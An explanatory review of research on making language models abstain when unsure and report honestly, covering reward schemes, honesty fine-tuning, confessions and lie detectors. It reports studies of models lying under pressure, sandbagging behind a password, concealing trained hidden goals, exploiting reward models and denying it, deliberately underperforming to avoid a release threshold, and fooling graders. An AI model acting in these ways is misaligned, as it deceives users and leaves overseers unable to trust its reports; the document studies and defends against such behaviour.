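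The system view therefore seems right about the link from the world to the evidence. The link from the evidence to the answer depends largely on the model, and models can learn to strengthen it. Following a document is also the best candidate so far for a state that a model can enter and leave. Minder and colleagues switched this state on and off without changing the weights. They also identified an internal cause, and intervening on it worked on questions unlike those used to find it. They did not test abstention, because every question had an answer in both the text and the model's stored knowledge.

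This state is still narrower than a factual mode. If the supplied text were a novel in which the Australian parliament sits in Sydney, a model set to follow the text would answer "Sydney". The same setting would make the model right about the novel and wrong about Australia.

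## Training on correct examples and rewarding correct answers

Zhang and colleagues' search agent gave fewer wrong answers because its reward made abstaining worthwhile. Making abstaining worthwhile also works for models that answer from stored knowledge. Training a model on correct answers, a more obvious way to make it factual, can teach it to guess.

### How correct examples can teach guessing

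In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions with approved answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The loss, or measure of error, is cross-entropy, as in pretraining. An example changes the weights little if its answer already has a high probability, and much more if the answer is unfamiliar and so has a large loss.

Suppose the training set includes a stranger's birthday. The model starts by giving "I don't know" a probability of 80% and spreading the other 20% evenly over the calendar. The true date then has a probability of about 0.05%, and the loss is 7.5. Memorising the date would bring the loss close to zero. But, as in pretraining, the model can also lower the loss by replacing its abstentions with guesses, which here brings it to 5.9. That change needs no information about the stranger and carries over to everyone else whose birthday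 the model doesn't know, so a training set containing only true statements can still teach the model to guess.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, training on new facts can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. The title of Katie Kang and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests that changing the unfamiliar examples could help.

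*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it without documents to consult. Wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%. The model had abstained on about 15% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Right answers also fell, from 40.1% to 28.9%, which the loss of abstention can't explain. Training on answers without reasoning may have made the model less likely to reason before answering, since its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 83.0% to 16.3%.

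Wei and colleagues also tried the remedy with an existing method, R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the approved answer with "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers on CRAG to 39.5%, but right answers fell further, to 25.8%. In a version trained with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell by ten points and right ones stayed about the same. On the mathematics problems, however, an R-Tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time, apparently having learned to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it.

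### Verified facts and familiar facts

If unfamiliar facts cause the problem, a model might do better with training text that agrees with what it has already learned, even if some of that text is false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten versions of each item. A program split the text into single claims and filtered them, and another model joined the remaining claims into a new text. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. The other kept claims that a truth probe, reading the model's activations, rated true.

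The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral 7B. The number of claims excludes replies in which the model abstained.

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own, claims picked at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
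| The model's own, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own text worked better than training on Wikipedia. Selecting that text with the probe worked better than checking it against Wikipedia, although the probe let through more false claims. Training on verified text sometimes made a model less accurate. After Llama 2 7B was trained on Wikipedia's plot summaries, the share of its claims about plots that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8%.

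Training on randomly chosen claims already raised the share from 29.6% to 53.4%, so about half of the gain in the table comes from writing less. The original model wrote roughly 19 supported claims per biography, and the best trained one wrote about eight. The researchers kept all the training texts equally short, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but the comparison with the original model partly reflects length. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from teaching the model to make vaguer statements, which are easier to get right.

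### What a scoring rule rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of what to write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program raises the probability of answers that score well. How the grader scores answers therefore determines whether training encourages the model to guess.

If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a model's average score for answering is its chance of being right, while abstaining always scores 0. Guessing a birthday therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even though the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who are always taking an exam. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

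A penalty changes this. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering earns

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive only if q is above 50%. To set the threshold at some other level t, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is above t. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. The table shows what answering earns on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

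| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

One can also keep the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and give abstaining a reward r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2q − 1 is greater than r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining moves the threshold to 75%, and a reward of −0.5 moves it to 25%.

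These calculations assume that the model has some internal signal of how likely it is to be right.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage = (rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

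Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. If training rewards only right answers, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this question. With the penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each abstention has an advantage of +1. The model becomes more likely to abstain on questions of this kind.

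If the group instead contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.25, and the abstention scores below it. In general, training favours abstaining when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true. This applies the same 50% threshold, estimated from a few samples, so nobody has to mark in advance which questions the model knows.

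### Moving the threshold

TruthRL combines the penalty of 1 with GRPO. Wei and colleagues also trained models with other rewards for abstaining, and with a reward that treated abstaining as a wrong answer. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved documents. The thresholds follow from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
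|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The trained models match the theory quite well. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75%, the last step in the table, should make a model abstain on questions it had a 50 to 75% chance of answering correctly. Abstentions rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the abandoned answers would have been right. The first step also fits, at 17% against a predicted 0 to 25%. The middle step doesn't fit, at 13% against a predicted minimum of 25%. This is a rough check because each row is a separately trained model, but it suggests that the reward changed how confident a model had to be before it answered, and that its confidence estimates were already fairly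 good.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the same reward on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, abstaining not offered | | 67.5% | 32.5% | |
| No training, abstaining offered | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
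| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The first threshold explains why the model never abstained with a reward of −0.5. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

Jha and colleagues emphasise that wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the 32.5% comes from a model that had no way to abstain. Compared with the model that could abstain, wrong answers fell by 17 points, and so did right answers. Abstaining equally often but at random would have left about 17% wrong and 41% right, so the trained model was somewhat selective about when it abstained, though the test had only around 100 questions, which makes this uncertain. A smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3.

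On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite failed in the opposite way. It almost never abstained before training, so the groups contained no abstentions to reinforce, and it never abstained afterwards. Supervised examples of "I don't know" got it to abstain, but correct answers fell from about 46% to 35% in the better of the two versions Jha and colleagues compare.

### Collapse into constant abstention

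In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model comes to abstain on everything. Early in training, the most common groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups push the model towards abstaining, and some of that push spreads to questions it could have answered. As the model abstains more, fewer groups contain right answers, so there is less to push it back towards answering. Once the model always abstains, all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. In one of their runs with the TruthRL reward, the model reached this point within the first steps.

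The remedy combines a reward that depends on the group of answers with a two-stage schedule. If at least one answer in the group is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining scores 1. In the first stage, half of the questions use the plain rule of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a group of only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. When the first stage used the plain rule for every question, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back, for the same reason that Granite never learned it.

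Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and also tested it on biomedical questions.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | Biomedical: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
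| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

A lower threshold for answering explains part of the difference between the last two rows. Take a group of eight in which the other seven all attempt an answer. Under KARL's reward, abstaining is rewarded only if all seven are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)⁷. Answering is rewarded with probability q, which is larger once q exceeds about 20%. KARL should therefore answer more questions and make more mistakes than TruthRL, which matches the results.

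But the TruthRL model also seems to have abstained more often than its own 50% threshold called for. KARL answered about 24 percentage points more of the biomedical questions, and 77% of the extra answers were right. A model that applied the 50% threshold exactly would have answered most of those questions. Some of the extra right answers may come from better recall after KARL's first stage, but the pattern is consistent with too many early groups having rewarded abstaining.

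### Rewarding the absence of errors

A different design gives abstaining the same reward as a right answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response 1 point if nothing in it contradicted a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. On the score alone, a model could do no better than to abstain every time. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

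objective = reward − β × (distance from the original model)

If the model is right 98% of the time on a question, abstaining gains only 0.02, which may not be worth the change. If it is right 10% of the time, abstaining gains 0.9. The size of β therefore helps determine when the model abstains, as the threshold does in TruthRL. When β was too small, the model learned to write very short answers with almost no content.

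Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary requests to chatbots and tested it on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. Before this training, the model answered 71.2% of the questions wrong, although the prompt told it to say "I don't know" when it was unsure. Afterward, it abstained on 55.2% and was wrong on 26.8%. The share of right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. If the model had abstained that often at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers.

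The method also worked on longer texts, though a large share of the remaining claims were still false. It cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6 but hardly changed the number of correct claims (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The fine-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, lost more than half of its supported claims.

Making the reward all-or-nothing seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that web pages supported, the model learned to add true but irrelevant claims and to stay general. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of overall answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it almost unchanged at 53.9. A reward for general quality, with no check against sources, slightly increased false claims in long answers.

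### A threshold in the prompt

In all these experiments, the developer sets the confidence threshold during training. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating it in the question instead, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The same model could then be used in a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does little harm, and in a hospital, where it could do serious harm.

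Earlier attempts to train such a model failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. In the group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, a penalty of 9 makes the rewards −9, −9, 0 and 0. The mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1, the same as with a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

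He and colleagues removed the division. Questions with high targets then dominated training because their penalties were so large, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions. At a target of 90%, a right answer eventually scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9. The ratio of reward to penalty is still 1 to 9, so the threshold doesn't change.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target changes the model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee the requested accuracy, since a user who asks for 90% gets about 81%.

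*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to give its confidence along with its answer. A program withholds the answer if the confidence is below a threshold t, which the model isn't told. The reward averages the score over many thresholds. If all thresholds are equally likely, the reward resembles the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. The threshold varies continuously, and the paper calls the two ends of its range a "test-taker" mode and a "fully honest" mode.

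### Questions outside the training data

A model that has learned to recognise when it doesn't know an answer should also abstain sensibly on subjects it wasn't trained on. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, and the table shows how Llama 3.1 8B then performed on other question sets. It had no documents to consult for the first three.

| Test | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
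|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.9% | 43.8% | 49.2% | 30.9% |
| HotpotQA (two facts per question) | 34.0% | 33.2% | 53.9% | 18.9% |
| MuSiQue (several facts per question) | 10.5% | 8.2% | 64.7% | 16.0% |
| School mathematics | 83.0% | 84.6% | 16.3% | 12.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the model gave far fewer wrong answers to the factual questions and almost as many right ones. It abstained on only 2.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 91.3% after R-Tuning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something more general than a phrase or a list of facts.

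Gao and colleagues got a worse result with the same reward after training on Natural Questions. Correct answers fell by 17 points on biomedical questions and by 11 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The two studies used different training data, which may be enough to make a model too cautious. KARL kept its biomedical accuracy, and also lost almost none of it with Qwen2.5 7B, though wrong answers fell less, from 35.0% to 21.8%.

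Supervised training also seemed to transfer across subjects. After Mistral was trained on its own plot summaries, filtered by the probe, 68.6% of the claims in its biographies had support, up from 29.6%. But the biographies were also less than a quarter as long, and the cross-subject tests did not include randomly chosen claims as a comparison, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from brevity.

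The hardest test of transfer covers questions that can't be answered however much a model knows, such as those with a false premise or missing context. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used AbstentionBench, which includes 31 sets of mostly such questions, to test an adjusted version of the TruthRL method. In this version, abstaining gained or lost advantage depending on the share of attempts in the group that were right. It did better than the original on 17 of the 31 sets. If a coin toss decided each set, a result at least that good would occur more than a third of the time, and each figure comes from a single training run, so there is little reason to think the adjustment helps on these questions.

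### Knowledge, a threshold or a mode

Training a model to abstain doesn't seem to add knowledge. When Chen and colleagues told their model to give its best guess on every PopQA question, it got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. The effect of simply rewarding right answers is harder to interpret, since it raised accuracy on biomedical questions by ten points. Training on general search questions can't have supplied many biomedical facts, so the model more likely got better at recalling facts it already had, or at phrasing answers in a way the grader accepted.

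A change of threshold explains much more of the evidence, including why abstentions steadily replace wrong answers as the reward rises. But a stricter threshold alone would not improve decisions about when to answer, as Nguyen and colleagues' changes to the abstention circuit showed. In Chen and colleagues' model, wrong answers fell by 44 points while right answers fell by only about two. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make the decision depend more closely on whether the model can answer correctly, perhaps by drawing on internal signals that previously did not affect it.

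The result has some features of a mode. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on most PopQA questions when the prompt allowed it and, with the same weights, answered them when the prompt asked for a best guess. Before training, permission to abstain had little effect. He and colleagues made the same kind of control adjustable along a scale.

None of these studies examined the model's activations, so it isn't clear that the two instructions put the model into different internal states. They also didn't test whether the model still invents freely in a story while holding back in a factual answer, although the stable AlpacaEval score suggests that the training didn't harm ordinary writing. The training seems best described as producing an adjustable threshold for answering.

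That threshold also depends on the grader. If the answer key or the web pages contain a popular misconception, the model gets more reward for repeating it than for correcting it, even if its stored information is right. Honesty fine-tuning tries to make the model's answers match what its information supports.

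## Training a separate honest output

A developer who wants a model to report what its information supports can train the whole assistant to be honest, or can set aside a marked part of the output and train that part only for honesty. The second approach is the most direct attempt so far to build something like a factual mode. Both assume that models sometimes state the opposite of what they know.

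### Knowing a fact and stating its opposite

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 1,500 examples. Each example has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. If the fact is that 11.4% of Americans were poor in 2020, the pressure prompt might ask for a press release on behalf of an official who wants poverty to look rare. The researchers asked the model the neutral question three times and counted the answers as its belief if they were consistent.

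The table shows how the benchmark would score four invented cases.

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 20% | 11.4% | No | No |

Accuracy here depends on the neutral answer, so the model in the last row counts as inaccurate and dishonest even though its public statement is true.

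Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. None was openly honest on more than 46%, because many replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Learning more facts evidently didn't make the models more likely to report them under pressure. Newer models have replaced all ten, but this pattern may still hold.

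The results from Ren and colleagues show that a model's assertions can differ from its own information. "Lying" may not be the right word for this, because a model writing a press release could just be playing a part. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction, but they built the intention to mislead into their scenarios and did not check whether the model had it.

### Training a model to own up

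Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, looked for a "truth serum", a way to make any model truthful to the best of its knowledge. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, regardless of the model's intention. They used five settings in which a Claude model conceals something.

| Setting | What the model conceals | Why |
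|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact it states correctly when asked neutrally | The role in the prompt |
| Harm Pressure | The right answer to a multiple-choice question | The user seems to want to cause harm |
| Password Lock | Its ability to solve mathematics problems | Training to do worse unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | A coded instruction that it can read and follow | Training to deny knowing of it |
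| Auditing Game | A goal it acquired in training, which leads it to do things like add chocolate to recipes | Training not to reveal the goal |

The researchers excluded training data about these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer. They trained the model on unrelated conversations instead. In one, the system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the model learns to say it was not. In other examples, the model learns to say yes when a user asks whether it has deceptive instructions.

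This honesty fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. The model can't have learned the concealed facts from conversations about brakes, so it must already have had them. Training on computer code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come only from further training weakening the training to lie. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised the rate to 65%.

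The improvement was uneven. Combining fine-tuning and prompting reached about 80% or more on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint, but only 58% on Password Lock. The Auditing Game was the hardest, with 36% for fine-tuning and 10% for prompting. Some training conversations resemble MASK, so the MASK result is weaker evidence of transfer.

It isn't clear that the model knew its answers on Password Lock were wrong. When the researchers had it continue the conversation in the user's voice, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called its correct ones wrong 40% of the time.

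### An honest-only block

Wang and colleagues also tried to confine honesty to a special part of the output. When the user's message included a marker for an honest reply, the model wrote that reply between special tags. They trained the model in this format using only honest replies. Ideally, the tagged replies would draw on the assistant's knowledge without its dishonest habits.

This didn't clearly work. Training the block to be honest did no better than training the whole assistant to be honest. The researchers tried to separate the block more sharply from the ordinary assistant, in one version by training the ordinary assistant to lie, and in another by giving the block a formal style full of ASCII art. Neither helped. The models still sometimes lied inside the block. Training the block also made the ordinary assistant more honest, which Wang and colleagues call "propensity transfer".

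The leak in both directions counts against calling the block a mode, because entering or leaving a mode should change how closely the model's assertions follow its knowledge. The honest-only prompt is a better candidate. It raised the fine-tuned model's honesty from 52% to 65% with the same weights, and a user can remove it, so it works as a weak switch. The honesty rates don't show whether the model could still write fiction, and Wang and colleagues mention the loss of harmless role-play as a possible side effect of a truth serum.

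### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output that comes after the answer instead of replacing it. A system message asks the model for a report on its last answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report has three parts:

1. the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones
2. an analysis of whether it met each of them
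3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. These labels could fool a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the word counts.

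OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. If it misbehaved in 80%, it would have left 5.5% unconfessed. The 4.4% also has to be considered alongside the rate of false confessions, since a model that confessed to everything would score 0%.

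*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model shouldn't also learn to deceive the grader that scores its confessions. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. Training then favours the cheat. If denying the cheat would fool the confession grader half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time. The grader usually should, because the model can point to the evidence.

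An experiment with a weak grader supports this. As training went on, the model learned to fool the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate under the same grader. By the end, it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

The same comparison shows where the method could fail. If a grader would notice a subtle trick only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a full explanation of it 5% of the time, then staying silent succeeds 99% of the time and confessing succeeds 95% of the time, so training would favour silence. Barak has said that OpenAI is exploring heavy penalties for omissions and graders with more computing time than the model.

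### Honesty or thoroughness

Samuel Marks, who worked on the Anthropic study of honesty techniques, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. He argues that honesty training helps only where a model would otherwise have been dishonest. For example, training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice has no effect if it already says so. OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but it is unclear whether they gave it any reason to lie about it afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before the training. His best guess is that the training made the confessions more thorough.

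Boaz Barak accepts both points, about the tests and about the untrained model, but replies that the confessions still became better and more precise. He remains cautiously optimistic about a separate honest output. Gabriel Wu adds that the training grader judged reports in general, while the test grader judged them on one specific kind of misbehaviour, so the model had probably not just learned to satisfy the training grader. But Wu also reports that in the failures his team examined, the untrained model never left out misbehaviour on purpose, which supports Marks. Wu thinks honesty may have improved too, and that for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

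A later comparison by Barak and colleagues fits Marks's reading better. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to report that it had broken an instruction, where before it had said it was unsure. Training seems to have made the model's reports more decisive rather than stopped it from hiding misbehavior.

Confessions also got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to answer questions badly because a score above 50% would stop its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Most of these were borderline cases, but they suggest that a confession can describe what a model did without explaining why.

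Repeating the test with the weak grader, but without the confession reward, would settle part of the disagreement, but nobody had done this. Barak and Wu expect that confessions would not have improved without confession training. Marks weakly expects that they would have improved anyway, as the model became more familiar with its own tricks.

### The reasoning block as a precedent

Marks still thinks a separate honest output should be possible, because reasoning models already have something similar. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes write "let's hack" there, then cheat without mentioning it in the answer. Training mostly rewards the answer, so the model gains little by keeping its plans out of the reasoning.

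The precedent is imperfect, because a model with no incentive to hide an influence still has no incentive to mention it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. Unlike the reasoning, a confession is rewarded directly for honesty, and it works even when the model writes no reasoning. But its fixed format covers only the questions that the developers thought to ask. In Barak and colleagues' first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though the tests mostly measured the influence of hints, which confessions were not designed to report.

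### A removable honest persona

Dietz and colleagues tried to keep honest and dishonest habits from mixing by storing the honest persona in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can add to a model and remove. The model first answers with the adapter off. The program then turns the adapter on and adds text asking for a review, and the honest persona writes one that ends with a pass or a fail. Since the adapter is off during the answer, training the persona can't change how the model answers.

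To make training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task with a neutral prompt and with one that encouraged misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given both versions and wrote the reviews. The reviews could therefore draw on information that isn't available from the answer alone, which should discourage the persona from just imitating an outside critic.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit made-up preferences of a reward model and to deny doing so. Half of the answers exploited a preference and half did not.

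| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues contrast their 96% with a baseline near 0%, but the two figures are different measures. The model without the adapter scores 50% on the average in the last column because it passes everything. The comparison with ordinary Llama isn't quite fair either, since Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer.

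The written reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge. In one, the persona explained that it had mentioned a country's population because its reward model gave higher scores for doing so. An outsider could not have known about this preference, because it was made up. The persona could also list some of the preferences in an empty conversation, with no answer to review.

In the most accurate version, the adapter was also on while the model reprocessed the conversation, which slightly altered the activations available to the persona. Turning it on only for the review preserved the original activations but lowered the score to 84.8%. The persona's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on having the exact activations from when the model answered, and much of the relevant knowledge is probably in the weights.

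The adapter is the cleanest switch of these methods because removing it restores the original model exactly. But the two states have different weights, so strictly speaking it switches between two closely related models. The honest model also only reviews answers, and the user still gets the original model's dishonest answers.

### Models trained to censor

Most of these experiments relied on dishonesty that researchers had created for the purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied open models from Chinese developers, which often give false or evasive answers about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the facts. The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that GPT-5.2 had generated,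 paired them with more than 1,500 facts, and collected ten answers to each question.

Honesty fine-tuning on unrelated subjects had its largest effect on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, raising the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. A fact counts as recovered if the model's ten answers together state it correctly more often than they contradict it, so someone who read only one answer would see fewer of the facts.

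Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship, so part of the gain may not come from training for honesty. Training on honesty data worked better, but none of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried removed every falsehood.

The censored models judged the accuracy of their own answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. But the results depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last response was inaccurate, it said it was more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

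### Lie detectors and new kinds of lie

Similarly, in tests with Claude, Wang and colleagues found that models asked to judge their own transcripts separated lies from honest statements with an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty fine-tuning with an honest-only prompt raised this to 0.88. An obvious next step is to train a model specifically to detect its own lies.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to detect lies. They collected lies from 12 settings, trained each detector on half of the kinds of lie, and tested it on the other half. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds, it was about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt.

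The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lies. Training them on one kind of false denial of ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also pretended to be less able than it was, but training them on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

One possible reason is that a model may lack information about why it gave an answer. In some of the tests, stars marked the correct options in the example questions, and the researchers then put a star next to a wrong option. The model chose the starred option and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star, the model cannot report that the star influenced its answer. Hopkins and colleagues suggest two other explanations: some supposed lies may be automatic reactions to a cue, and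 playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes.

The labels were also unreliable. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, so some of the failure to transfer may come from disagreement about what counts as a lie.

Split Personality Training transferred better, with 90.6% accuracy on new topics for Qwen3-14B. But its reviewer was told what kind of problem to look for and wrote out an explanation, whereas Hopkins and colleagues' detectors gave a one-letter answer. The studies also used different models and kinds of misbehaviour, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

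### What honesty can't supply

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions under pressure. It has the right answer to 700, a false belief about 100 and no information about the other 200. The table shows what perfect honesty would change. Its figures are invented and leave out lucky guesses.

| What the model has stored | Answers under pressure | Answers with perfect honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (700) | 550 right, 150 wrong | 700 right |
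| A false belief (100) | 100 wrong | 100 wrong |
| Nothing (200) | 200 invented | 200 "I don't know", if the model can tell |

An honest model correctly states the 150 facts that it knew but had misstated. It still repeats its false beliefs, because it reports whatever it believes. Correcting those errors requires better training data, or documents and tools.

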